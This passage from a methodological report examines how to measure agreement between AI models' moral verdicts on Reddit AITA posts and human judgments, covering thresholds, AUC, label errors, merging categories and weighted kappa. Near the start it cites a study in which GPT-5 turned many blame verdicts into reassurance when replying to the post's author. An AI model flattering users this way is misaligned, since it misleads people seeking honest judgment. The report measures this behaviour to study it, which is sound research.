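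The extra sentence hardly changed how well Llama separated the posts, but it made the model condemn nearly everyone. On AITA's usual mix, its accuracy would drop from 63% to 35%. For GPT-4o, the same sentence raised accuracy on the balanced sample but would lower it at 18% YTA, while d′ fell slightly. A researcher with only the balanced sample might conclude that the prompt had improved GPT-4o's moral judgment, when it had mostly made a lenient model less lenient. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives a similar warning about models that assess building damage. If a benchmark contains many severe cases, a model that flags more readily can gain accuracy even if it discriminates no better, or worse.

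A model's threshold for answering YTA can move easily. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), GPT-5 first judged AITA posts independently and then replied to the person who wrote them. In the replies, 40.6% of its YTA verdicts became NTA, while only 3.5% of its NTA verdicts became YTA. Noise alone would not produce such a one-sided shift. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding emotionally neutral, irrelevant text to the prompt cut a small Qwen model's YTA rate from 49% to 22%, though GPT-4.1's rate stayed near 6%. The format of the task can also matter. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash answered NTA to about 27% of 1,000 contested posts when judging alone and to about 51% in the opening round of a debate, before it had seen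 the other model's answer.

A single threshold is a simplification. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each post with the genders swapped, and found that making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of a YTA verdict by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. The models in effect apply different thresholds to people in conflict with women and people in conflict with men, a difference that one value of c for the whole sample would hide.

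### Ranking measures

The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of post. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) as a measure that doesn't need this assumption. The curve plots H against F for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen YTA post gets a higher blame score than a randomly chosen NTA post, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

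Suppose a model scores ten posts for blame, from 0 to 1 (invented figures). Reddit condemned two of the narrators.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Reddit: YTA | 0.90, 0.70 |
| Reddit: NTA | 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

The YTA post has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one YTA post and one NTA post, so AUC is 15/16 = 0.94. But if the model condemns everyone who scores above 0.5, it condemns six people, four of them wrongly, and its accuracy is 60%, below the 80% it would get by always answering NTA. Raising the threshold to 0.67 removes three of the four errors and brings accuracy to 90%. The high AUC shows that the model ranked the posts well and that its low accuracy came mainly from the threshold.

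Calculating AUC requires a score for each post as well as a verdict. *MoVa* (2025) derives this score from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words. If the model answers 1 for a moral label, the method looks for 0 among the 20 most likely alternatives and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If the opposite answer isn't among the 20, the model's answer gets a probability of 1. A very confident model will therefore have many tied scores, and its AUC may understate how well it could rank the posts. When a model's provider does not reveal probabilities, the share of YTA answers over repeated runs can serve as a rough score.

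When software calculates an "AUC" from yes-or-no verdicts, the result equals balanced accuracy, because the curve has only one point between its ends. For Li and colleagues' majority vote, this gives 0.77. Under the normal-curve assumptions behind d′, the full AUC would be about 0.88 (calculated here), so the two figures should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

A model can rank posts well and still give poor verdicts. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), a small language model trained to detect moral foundations had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90, but its F1 scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. F1 depends on both the threshold and how rare the label is. *Less Is Moral* (2026) reports both AUC and F1, and uses the same procedure to set every model's threshold so that no model looks better just because its threshold was lucky. Researchers who adjust thresholds should do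 so on posts they don't use for evaluation. They should also report accuracy at the model's own threshold, because people who ask a chatbot whether they were in the wrong see only its verdict.

### Errors in the reference verdicts

The reference verdicts, treated so far as correct, may themselves be wrong. A top comment may not represent the thread, and a paid annotator may misread a story. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three people rechecked the labels of 229 short descriptions of acts. Their majority label matched the original moral foundation for 86.5% of the acts, and their median rating matched the original intensity for 90.4%. An error rate of around 10% is therefore plausible for some moral datasets, although some of the mismatches may be the checkers' own mistakes.

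Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 95% of cases, where "right" means whatever the reference was supposed to record, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent and there are only two verdicts, the model matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10). Its accuracy comes out as 86%. A perfect model would get 90%. The errors also shrink differences between models, so that one that is right on 90% of cases scores 82%, four points behind instead of five. With an independent error rate e, the true figure is

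true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

When verdicts are skewed, labelling errors distort the scores for the rare verdict more. If 10% of narrators deserve YTA and a tenth of all labels are flipped at random, 9% of posts are correctly labelled YTA and another 9% are wrongly labelled YTA. A model that judged every post correctly would have a recall of only 50% for YTA and a kappa of 0.59 (calculated here). Using the majority verdict of several judges reduces this kind of error.

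Expert references have faults too. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark that scores models' moral analyses against checklists written by philosophers. They found that 44% of the checklist items broke the benchmark's rule that items should be general, and rewriting those items raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Some of that gain may have come from making the items easier to satisfy.

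Accuracy can overstate how often a model is right if the model repeats the annotators' mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that reproduced every label would score 100% but be right on only 90% of cases. With two possible verdicts, accuracy overstates how often a model is right if the model repeats more than half of the wrong labels, and understates it if the model repeats fewer than half (calculated here). Accuracy against these labels can't overstate the performance of a model that is right on 95% of cases, because the model is wrong on only 5% of cases and so can repeat at most half of the wrong labels.

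Language models have had ample opportunity to learn Reddit's mistaken verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to retell 22,451 posts from Reddit's AITA forum without the forum's vocabulary, so that a model would not recognise their source. When asked three times whether each retelling seemed to come from AITA, GPT-4o-mini said no every time for only 7.2% of them. A model that recognises the forum has not necessarily memorised the verdict, but recognition may be enough to make it answer as the forum would.

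Bias that a model shares with the human verdicts raises its accuracy, just as shared mistakes do. Cheng and colleagues found that models identified blameworthy narrators more often when the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and missed them more often when it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. They report that this exaggerates a tendency already present in Reddit's verdicts. Where Reddit's verdict depends on gender, a model with the same bias is more likely to match it.

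Researchers who suspect bad labels often recheck only the posts where the model and the reference disagree. This can find label errors that lowered the model's accuracy, but not errors that the model also made, so the corrected accuracy can only go up. For a fair check, new judges who see neither verdict should also label a random sample of the posts where the two agree.

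## Merging verdict categories and pooling datasets

Whether a model's answer matches a human one depends on which answers count as the same verdict. If the Reddit verdict is ESH and the model's is YTA, the two disagree in a study with five labels but agree in one that records only whether the narrator was at fault. Researchers also choose whether to combine several datasets into one score, and both choices can change kappa considerably.

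### Five labels, two questions

Four of the five AITA labels combine the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

| | Other party at fault | Other party not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrator at fault** | ESH | YTA |
| **Narrator not at fault** | NTA | NAH |

Chen and colleagues merge the labels by row, which keeps the judgement of the narrator and discards the judgement of the other party. This suits a study of what models tell people who ask whether they were in the wrong, but it suits a study of favouritism towards the narrator less well. If a model answers ESH where Reddit answered YTA, it has moved part of the blame onto the other party, yet the merged verdicts match. Merging by column instead (ESH with NTA, and YTA with NAH) gives a second kappa from the same data, which measures agreement about the other party.

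The result also depends on whether labels are merged before or after the votes are counted. Suppose 40% of a thread's commenters answer NTA, 35% YTA and 25% ESH. Lourie and colleagues give each story its most common label, so this one would be NTA. Chen and colleagues merge the labels before they count, so the YTA and ESH votes combine into 60% who think the narrator was at fault.

INFO fits neither row, since a commenter who asks for more information has not cleared anyone. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, has a medical example of merging "don't know" with "no", in which 94 people answered a question about coughing on a form and again in an interview. The merger raises raw agreement between the two sets of answers from 73% to 78% but lowers kappa from 0.41 to 0.39 (calculated here from the counts).

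Merging can never lower raw agreement, because every match remains a match, but it makes chance agreement more likely. In Lourie and colleagues' development set, 54.4% of the individual judgments were NTA, 29.8% YTA, 8.9% NAH, 4.8% ESH and 2.1% INFO. Two raters who used the labels at those rates without reading the stories would agree 40% of the time. Dropping INFO and merging NAH with NTA and ESH with YTA would raise that to 54% (calculated here).

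### Labelling free-form replies

Merging categories raised agreement considerably in a check that van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Models given a post without instructions replied with free-form advice, which GPT-4.1-mini sorted into five categories, four for blame verdicts and one for replies without a verdict. To test this kind of sorting, two people independently labelled a sample of 100 replies that deliberately included many ambiguous ones. With five categories, they agreed on 66.1% and kappa was 0.57. They differed mainly over whether a reply meant ESH or YTA, and whether it meant NAH or gave no verdict. With two categories, narrator blamed or not, they agreed on 88.7% and kappa was 0.76.

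The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for five categories, 67.8% and 0.588, based on the 59 replies left after removing duplicates. Since 66.1% is 39 out of 59 and 67.8% is 40 out of 59, the figures in the main text probably also come from 59 replies, not 100. The 88.7% fits neither total but would fit 47 matches out of 53, so the two-category comparison may leave out six replies, perhaps because they contained no verdict. The two kappas would then describe slightly different sets of replies.

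With five categories, GPT-4.1-mini agreed less well with the two people than they did with each other. It matched one of them on 47.5% of replies and the other on 55.9%. The appendix summarises the kappas as 0.35–0.45, although its table has 0.356 and 0.465. With two categories, the model's kappas with the two people were 0.79–0.90, higher than the 0.76 between them.

That improvement should be read cautiously. GPT-4.1-mini found no verdict in 40% of the replies, whereas the people found none in 15–19%, so their labels must differ on at least 21% of the replies. If the two-category comparison leaves out replies without a verdict, the high kappas cover at most the 60% on which GPT-4.1-mini chose a side and exclude its most common error.

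Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suspect that GPT-4.1-mini treats hedged advice as an abstention. But a gently worded reply can still contain a verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote Reddit comments that blamed the poster so that the comments engaged more with the poster's point of view. 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict.

With the standard prompt, 38.2% of the models' verdicts were YTA. Without instructions, 9.2% were, and GPT-4.1-mini found no verdict in 21% of the replies to unaltered posts. Some of the drop in blame may therefore come from sorting errors rather than from the models' replies.

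Merging also affects some models more than others. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded the posts, 72% of GPT-4.1's verdict changes did not switch the narrator between blamed and cleared, compared with 22% of Qwen 2.5's, because Qwen seldom used the labels for shared or absent blame. Merging the five verdicts into two would therefore make GPT-4.1 look much more stable, but Qwen only slightly more so.

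### When merging raises or lowers kappa

Kappa and alpha both equal 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Merging two labels removes the mismatches between them from both quantities, so kappa rises only if observed disagreement falls by a larger proportion than expected disagreement. In the check on free-form replies, observed disagreement fell by two-thirds, from 33.9% to 11.3%. Expected disagreement, calculated from the published kappas, fell by only about two-fifths, from 79% to 47%.

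Merging verdict categories can also lower kappa. In an invented example, a model and Reddit each judge the same 99 posts and each give 33 NTA, 33 YTA and 33 ESH verdicts, and the model confuses only YTA and ESH.

| | Reddit: NTA | Reddit: YTA | Reddit: ESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: NTA** | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| **Model: YTA** | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| **Model: ESH** | 0 | 11 | 22 |

| Verdicts (calculated here) | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
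|---|---|---|---|
| NTA, YTA and ESH kept separate | 78% | 33% | 0.67 |
| YTA merged with ESH | 100% | 56% | 1.00 |
| NTA merged with YTA | 78% | 56% | 0.50 |

Merging NTA with YTA removes no mismatches, because the model never confuses them, but it raises chance agreement from 33% to 56%. Both merged kappas are correct. The model's verdicts always match the human verdicts on whether the narrator was at fault, which gives 1.00, but match much less reliably on whether both sides were, which gives 0.50.

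Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that almost any table with three or more categories has at least one pair that raises kappa when merged and at least one other pair that lowers it. The exceptions are trivial tables, such as one in which every cell is equal. He also adapts a 1986 result by Hubert Schouten to show when merging a particular pair raises kappa. It does so if the ratio of observed to chance-expected mismatches between the two categories is higher than the same ratio for the whole table. In the invented table, the ratio is 1 for YTA and ESH, 0 for NTA and YTA, and one-third overall.

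In *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, Warrens (2011) proved a second theorem, that the original kappa is a weighted average of the kappas from all the mergers of a given type, with 1 − Pe as the weights. Unless the merged kappas are all equal, some must therefore be higher than the original and some lower, which makes the first theorem less surprising. For the 99 posts, merging each of the three possible pairs gives kappas of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.50 with equal weights, and their average is the original 0.67. Warrens (2012), in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*, extended the first theorem to coefficients for more than two raters.

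Merging categories can change kappa widely in real data. One of Warrens's examples is a table that sorts 3,500 British fathers and their sons into five categories of occupational status, and its kappa is 0.18. Merging categories step by step until only two remain can raise kappa to 0.41 or lower it to −0.28. Someone who chose the categories after seeing the table could therefore report either strong inheritance of status or that sons share their fathers' status less often than expected by chance.

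A rise in kappa after merging may still be informative, because it suggests that raters easily confuse the merged categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. A language model and a human expert labelled what became of the responding model's original claim, with a kappa of 0.52. Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised it to 0.67. Two human experts reached only 0.54 on the full set of labels, so the finer distinctions were apparently hard for people too. The paper reports kappa before and after merging, so readers can see how much the merger contributed.

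Warrens recommends reporting a kappa for each category as well as the overall kappa. Each category's kappa is calculated by merging all the other categories into one. These kappas are especially useful on AITA, where the rare labels hardly affect the overall kappa because it is a weighted average of the category kappas. If two raters both used the five labels at the rates of the top comments in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's 2025 sample, NTA and YTA would together carry about 83% of the weight, and ESH, NAH and INFO about 6% each (calculated here). A model could therefore be very poor at recognising shared blame (ESH) and still have a respectable five-label kappa.

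### Pooling tasks that have different labels

Some benchmarks combine tasks with different sets of verdicts. Machidon and colleagues took 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS. Depending on the part, the annotator decides whether an act is morally wrong, whether an excuse is reasonable, whether an expectation is reasonable, which of two options is better, or whether a person shows a certain trait. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority on 88.9% of items, and the highest kappa was 0.857. The human annotators agreed with one another almost as often (88.1%), but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.755.

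The gap comes from the chance term. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

Pe = (Po − κ)/(1 − κ),

which is about 0.22 for the best model and 0.51 for the human annotators (calculated here). Two labels can't produce the 0.22. If two raters agree on 88.9% of cases, their rates for a verdict can differ by at most 11.1 percentage points, and by the formula with the prevalence and bias indices, chance agreement is then at least ½(1 − 0.111²) = 0.49.

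The kappa for the models therefore seems to come from one list that pools the labels from several tasks. Ten equally common labels would give a chance agreement of 0.10. Chance agreement would be 0.22 if three of the five tasks shared one pair of labels, the other two each had their own pair, and raters used both labels in each pair equally often. Machidon and colleagues do not explain how they combined the tasks, so this is an inference.

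If it is right, the pooled kappa is too high. Chance agreement is calculated as if raters drew answers at random from the pooled list, so they might answer a question about an excuse with "option A is better". No real annotator could do that, so the calculation underestimates chance agreement. With two labels per task, each used half the time, chance agreement would be 0.5 and Claude's kappa would be 0.78. That is close to the 0.755 among the human annotators, whereas the pooled kappa of 0.857 looks clearly better.

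The table below gives the published agreement for two of the models, with the kappa each figure would imply if both labels were equally common (calculated for this report).

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement | Kappa | Gemma 12B: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 91.0% | 0.82 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Deontology (excuses) | 93.9% | 0.88 | 81.6% | 0.63 |
| Justice (expectations) | 82.0% | 0.64 | 81.0% | 0.62 |
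| Utilitarianism (two options) | 91.9% | 0.84 | 50.5% | 0.01 |
| Virtue (traits) | 86.0% | 0.72 | 88.0% | 0.76 |
| **Average** | **89%** | **0.78** | **78%** | **0.57** |

Gemma 12B, a small open model, did no better than chance at choosing between two options. Its pooled kappa, with a chance agreement of 0.22, would still be 0.72, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The average of its five separate kappas is 0.57, but a reader needs the separate kappas to see which task the model failed.

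### Pooling datasets with different skews

Pooling can inflate kappa even if every dataset uses the same two verdicts. Suppose a researcher combines 100 vignettes about moral violations, 90 of which people call wrong, with 100 Reddit posts, 10 of which they call wrong. A model answers "wrong" to every vignette and "not wrong" to every post. Its kappa is zero on each dataset because it never varies its verdict within one. On the pooled cases, it matches people 180 times out of 200. Both the model and people answer "wrong" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80.

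Such a model might be responding to the worse behaviour described in the vignettes. But it could get the same pooled kappa by responding to the format, since a vignette is one sentence long and a Reddit post has several paragraphs.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports the same effect outside ethics. People scored AI answers on several dimensions, such as completeness, and pooling all the dimensions gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. According to the paper, this is higher than the average of the separate values because differences between the dimensions add to the pooled figure.

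Pooling can also lower kappa if a model errs in opposite directions on different datasets. Suppose people condemn 30% of the cases in one dataset and 70% in another of the same size, while a model condemns 70% of the first and 30% of the second. They can agree on at most 60% of the cases in each dataset. At that level of agreement, kappa is 0.31 on each dataset but 0.20 on the pooled cases (calculated here).

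### Fixing the categories and averaging the results

Researchers should base the categories on the moral question and fix them before seeing any results. Five labels can be grouped in 51 ways, including keeping all five separate but excluding merging them all into one category. A researcher who tries several groupings and reports the highest kappa has learned little about the model. Warrens (2010) also doubts that it is sound to improve categories on statistical grounds alone, since merged categories may be more reliable but make less sense.

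Researchers also have to decide whether to ask the model for one of five labels and merge its answers, or to ask it directly whether the narrator was at fault. The choice matters because changing the task format can change the model's verdict. Either way, they can publish the full table of counts so that readers with a different question can merge the labels differently.

When a study covers several tasks or datasets, the researcher should calculate observed and expected agreement separately for each one. The researcher can then average the resulting kappas, which is simpler, or average the observed agreements and the expected agreements and put the two averages into the formula for kappa. Moons and Vandervieren describe both methods as ways to combine the categories of a codebook when two raters can assign several categories to the same text. They cite simulations by De Vries and colleagues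 in which the second method usually came closer to the true kappa. The second method also works when both raters give every case in one task the same verdict, which makes that task's kappa undefined. It is called "pooled kappa", although it calculates chance agreement within each category and so avoids the inflation that comes from pooling cases.

The second method gives less weight to skewed tasks, because it weights each task by 1 − Pe, where Pe is chance agreement. Suppose a model has a kappa of 0.8 on a balanced task (Pe = 0.5) and 0.1 on a skewed one (Pe = 0.9). The plain average is 0.45, while the second method gives 0.68. If both tasks matter equally to the moral question, the plain average is the fairer summary, though it will be unreliable when the skewed task contains few cases of the rarer verdict.

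## Turning Likert ratings into yes-or-no verdicts

When researchers use a multi-point scale to ask how wrong or acceptable an act is, they often merge neighbouring ratings into two verdicts before calculating agreement. The choice of cut point can change kappa, just as merging Reddit's labels can. But because the ratings are ordered, researchers can also measure agreement without cutting the scale.

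In the invented table below, people and a model each rate 100 vignettes from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable).

| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Model: 4 | Model: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 1** | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Human: 2** | 6 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| **Human: 3** | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| **Human: 4** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
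| **Human: 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 36 | 29 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 100 |

The ratings match exactly on 62 vignettes and differ by one point on the other 38. Ordinary kappa, which treats a one-point difference as complete disagreement, is 0.49.

### Four cuts through the same ratings

A five-point scale has four possible cuts. A cut at 3, for example, means that a rating of 3 or higher counts as "acceptable".

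| Cut (calculated here) | Acceptable to people | Acceptable to the model | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2 | 60% | 64% | 84% | 53% | 0.66 |
| At 3 | 35% | 35% | 90% | 55% | 0.78 |
| At 4 | 20% | 22% | 94% | 67% | 0.82 |
| At 5 | 8% | 10% | 94% | 84% | 0.63 |

Cutting the scale at 4 gives a kappa of 0.82 and cutting it at 5 gives 0.63, although the ratings and the raw agreement are the same in both cases.

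The differences arise partly because each cut leaves out disagreements between ratings on the same side of it. If a person rates a vignette 1 and the model rates it 2, the two verdicts differ only when the cut is at 2. There are 16 such mismatches between 1 and 2, 10 between 2 and 3, and 6 each between 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5. The cut at 4 therefore leaves out 32 of the 38 mismatches.

The prevalence of "acceptable" verdicts also depends on the cut. People find 20 vignettes acceptable when the cut is at 4 but only 8 when it is at 5, so chance agreement is much higher at 5. The same six mismatches also matter more when fewer vignettes are acceptable. The model's recall for "acceptable" is 18 out of 20 with the cut at 4, but only 6 out of 8 with the cut at 5.

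### Linear weighted kappa is an average of the cuts

Jacob Cohen published a *weighted kappa* for ordered ratings in 1968. It compares how far apart the two raters' ratings are with how far apart they would be by chance:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed distance)/(average distance expected by chance).

The chance term again comes from each rater's own rates. The *linear* version measures distance in points on the scale, so a 2 and a 4 are two points apart. In the table, the average observed distance is 0.38 and the expected distance is 1.423, which gives a linear weighted kappa of 0.73.

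This figure is also the average of the four kappas above, weighted by each cut's 1 − Pe. The proof has three steps.

1. The distance between two ratings equals the number of cuts at which they produce different verdicts. A 2 and a 4 differ when the cut is at 3 or 4, and match when it is at 2 or 5.
2. The average observed distance is therefore the sum of 1 − Po over all the cuts, and the expected distance is the sum of 1 − Pe.
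3. Linear kappa is then 1 − Σ(1 − Po)/Σ(1 − Pe), or Σ(Po − Pe)/Σ(1 − Pe). At each cut, Po − Pe equals (1 − Pe) times that cut's kappa, so the fraction is the weighted average.

With the figures from the table, it is (0.312 + 0.355 + 0.272 + 0.104)/(0.472 + 0.455 + 0.332 + 0.164) = 1.043/1.423 = 0.73. The cut at 5 has the least weight, about 12%, because it leaves the least room for agreement beyond chance.

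*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) credits Vanbelle and Albert with showing that linear kappa can be built from the two-verdict tables. Therefore, unless all the cuts give the same kappa, at least one gives a higher value than linear kappa, and a researcher who tries every cut can choose to report that one.

### Quadratic weights, ordinal alpha and interval alpha

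*Quadratic* weighted kappa squares the distances, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement, instead of four times. Warrens describes it as the most commonly used version. If two raters' ratings are unrelated, the expected squared distance is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means. In the invented table, that is 1.70 + 1.77 + 0.01 = 3.48. The observed squared distance is still 0.38, because every disagreement in the table is one point, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.38/3.48 = 0.89.

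Krippendorff's alpha can also use distances, but it estimates chance disagreement from pairs of ratings drawn from the whole pool. *Interval alpha* squares the distance in points, so it comes very close to quadratic kappa when the two raters have similar averages. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

*Ordinal alpha* measures how far apart two ratings are when all the pooled ratings are ranked, so it doesn't assume equal steps. To find this distance, a researcher counts the pooled ratings between the two points, adds half of those at each point, and squares the total. The people and the model together gave 76 ratings of 1 and 54 of 2, so the distance from 1 to 2 is (76 + 54)/2 = 65 before squaring. They gave 24 ratings of 4 and 18 of 5, so the distance from 4 to 5 is 21 before squaring. After squaring, a mismatch between 1 and 2 counts almost ten times as much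 as one between 4 and 5.

| Coefficient (calculated here) | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa | 0.49 |
| Nominal alpha (ratings treated as unordered) | 0.49 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.73 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.85 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.89 |
| Interval alpha | 0.89 |

Real ratings show similar jumps. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), people and models rated machine-written summaries of survey comments on a three-point scale. The people and Claude 2.1 gave the same rating 79% of the time, with a nominal alpha of 0.42 and an ordinal alpha of 0.60. Readers therefore can't interpret a "Krippendorff's alpha" for ratings unless the paper names the version.

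### The objections to quadratic weights

Quadratic kappa can be very high even when exact matches are fairly rare. In the invented table it is 0.89, although the model's rating differs from people's on more than a third of the vignettes. Whether 0.89 overstates agreement depends on what a one-point difference means. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, human checkers confirmed the original moral intensity of about 90% of the acts. All but one of the 22 mismatches were off by a single level, and quadratic kappa was 0.969. That is a fair summary if the levels are just points along a continuum, but if a later experiment treats two neighbouring levels as different conditions, the 22 mismatches matter more than 0.969 suggests.

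Warrens also shows that quadratic kappa can be unaffected by agreement on the middle rating. He gives three tables for a three-point scale that differ only in how often both raters choose the middle.

| Both chose the middle | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 29 cases | 45% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 of 50 cases | 68% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 of 100 cases | 84% | 0.54 | 0.50 |

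This happens when the scale has an odd number of points and one rater uses its two halves symmetrically, for example by giving as many 1s as 3s on a three-point scale. Extra matches in the middle then shrink the observed and expected squared distances by the same proportion, so their ratio does not change. The middle of a moral scale usually means "neutral" or "neither", so quadratic kappa could not then show whether a model recognises the acts that people consider neutral. Warrens recommends linear weights for anyone who wants a single number.

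Another objection, which Warrens attributes to Graham and Jackson, is that quadratic kappa tends to behave like a measure of association. When two raters have the same average and the same spread, it equals the ordinary correlation between their ratings. In the invented table, the correlation is 0.893 and quadratic kappa is 0.891 (calculated here). Quadratic kappa therefore mostly measures whether a model puts the vignettes in roughly the right order. Its defenders see this link to correlation as an advantage, because quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability for numerical scores.

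Quadratic kappa, like a correlation, also depends on how widely the cases are spread. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) gives an example in which two raters score three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, for a quadratic kappa of 0.50. If both give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, kappa rises to nearly 0.79, though they still disagree about the same two essays by the same amount. A researcher who adds a few atrocities and a few acts of kindness to a set of everyday dilemmas can raise a model's quadratic kappa in the same way without learning anything new about the dilemmas.

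### Ratings that bunch at one end

The opposite happens when all the cases are similar. Suppose the researcher had kept only the violations, the 65 vignettes that people rated 1 or 2. With the model's ratings unchanged, exact agreement is slightly higher than before, at 68%, and no model rating is more than a point from the human one. Yet linear kappa falls from 0.73 to 0.43, and quadratic kappa from 0.89 to 0.51 (calculated here). Weighted coefficients therefore don't remove the effect of a dominant verdict, because they still divide by the disagreement expected by chance.

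In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax lawyers rated a model's summaries of 28 legal issues from 1 to 5. Their ratings of the summaries' form matched 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but linear and quadratic kappa were both −0.11. Piccioli and colleagues attribute these values to the kappa paradox and prefer Gwet's AC2, the weighted version of AC1, which was 0.98.

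The published averages imply that one lawyer gave 24 fives and 4 fours, the other gave 26 fives and 2 fours, and they never gave a four to the same summary (calculated here). They agreed that the summaries were good, but their ratings show no sign of agreement on which ones were slightly worse. Their ratings of how general the issues were matched less often (64.3%), but quadratic kappa was higher, at 0.48, because those ratings varied more.

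### Distance without a correction for chance

Another option is to report the average distance itself. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does this for 400 norms from the Social Chemistry 101 dataset, such as "It's rude to mislead people about your health." A hundred norms came from each of four sources: two Reddit forums (AITA and one for confessions), the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories. For each norm, fifty people had estimated what share of people would agree with it, choosing from under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90% and over 90%, so the answers are guesses about public opinion rather than ratings of how wrong an act is.

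Galarnyk and colleagues put the same question to 11 models, numbered the options from 0 to 4, and measured the distance between each model's answer and the most common human answer. When human answers tied for most common, they averaged them. They point out that ordinary accuracy would score an answer one option away no better than one at the far end of the scale.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. The model Arctic was 0.51 options away from people on average when the prompt explained the options in a table, but 1.43 away when it explained them in a list (averages calculated here). Llama 3.1 405B was 0.63 away when the prompt didn't explain the options. It refused to answer on nine of the 400 norms, and Galarnyk and colleagues gave each refusal the maximum distance of 4. These refusals account for a seventh of its total distance, and without them its average would be about 0.55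 (calculated here).

Like raw accuracy, an average distance needs a baseline. A rater who always answered "75–90%" would be at most one option off on every norm that people expected at least half the population to share. If most of the norms are like that, this rater would have an average distance below 1, and GPT-4o's 0.96 without explanations might be no better. Galarnyk and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

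They report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.16 among the models and −0.032 among the people, but they don't say whether it used ordinal distances. The human figure is puzzling because, with 50 people rating every norm, alpha can't fall below about −0.02 (calculated here). It may come from comparing groups of people instead of individuals.

### Where to cut and what to do with neutral ratings

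When a scale has an odd number of points, the midpoint is itself a rating. A researcher who splits the scale there has to count that rating as acceptable, count it as unacceptable, keep it as a third verdict or drop it. Each choice gives a different result in the invented table.

| Treatment of a rating of 3 (calculated here) | Vignettes left | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a third verdict, "neutral" | 100 | 84% | 0.69 |
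| Count it as acceptable | 100 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Count it as unacceptable | 100 | 94% | 0.82 |
| Drop vignettes that people rated 3; count the model's 3s as acceptable | 85 | 94% | 0.85 |
| Drop vignettes that people rated 3; count the model's 3s as unacceptable | 85 | 98% | 0.93 |
| Drop vignettes that either side rated 3 | 78 | 100% | 1.00 |

Dropping every vignette that either side rated neutral produces perfect agreement because the two ratings in the table never differ by more than one point, so whenever they fall in different halves of the scale, one of them must be a 3. The 22 dropped vignettes therefore include every disagreement about whether an act is acceptable. Dropping the vignettes that people rated 3 at least has a clear meaning, since the result then applies to acts on which people take a side. Dropping vignettes because the model rated them 3 makes the set of vignettes it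 is scored on depend on its own answers.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives stories that divided people their own verdict in one score and leaves them out of another. The study took 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers and asked 25 people per story whether the act was permissible. A story's verdict was "yes" if more than 60% said yes and "no" if fewer than 40% did. The other 29 stories were "ambiguous". GPT-4, the best model tested, matched the three-way verdict 41.9% of the time, while always answering "ambiguous" would have matched 46.8% (calculated here). On the 33 unambiguous stories, however, GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.74, so it ranked permissible acts above impermissible ones more often than not.

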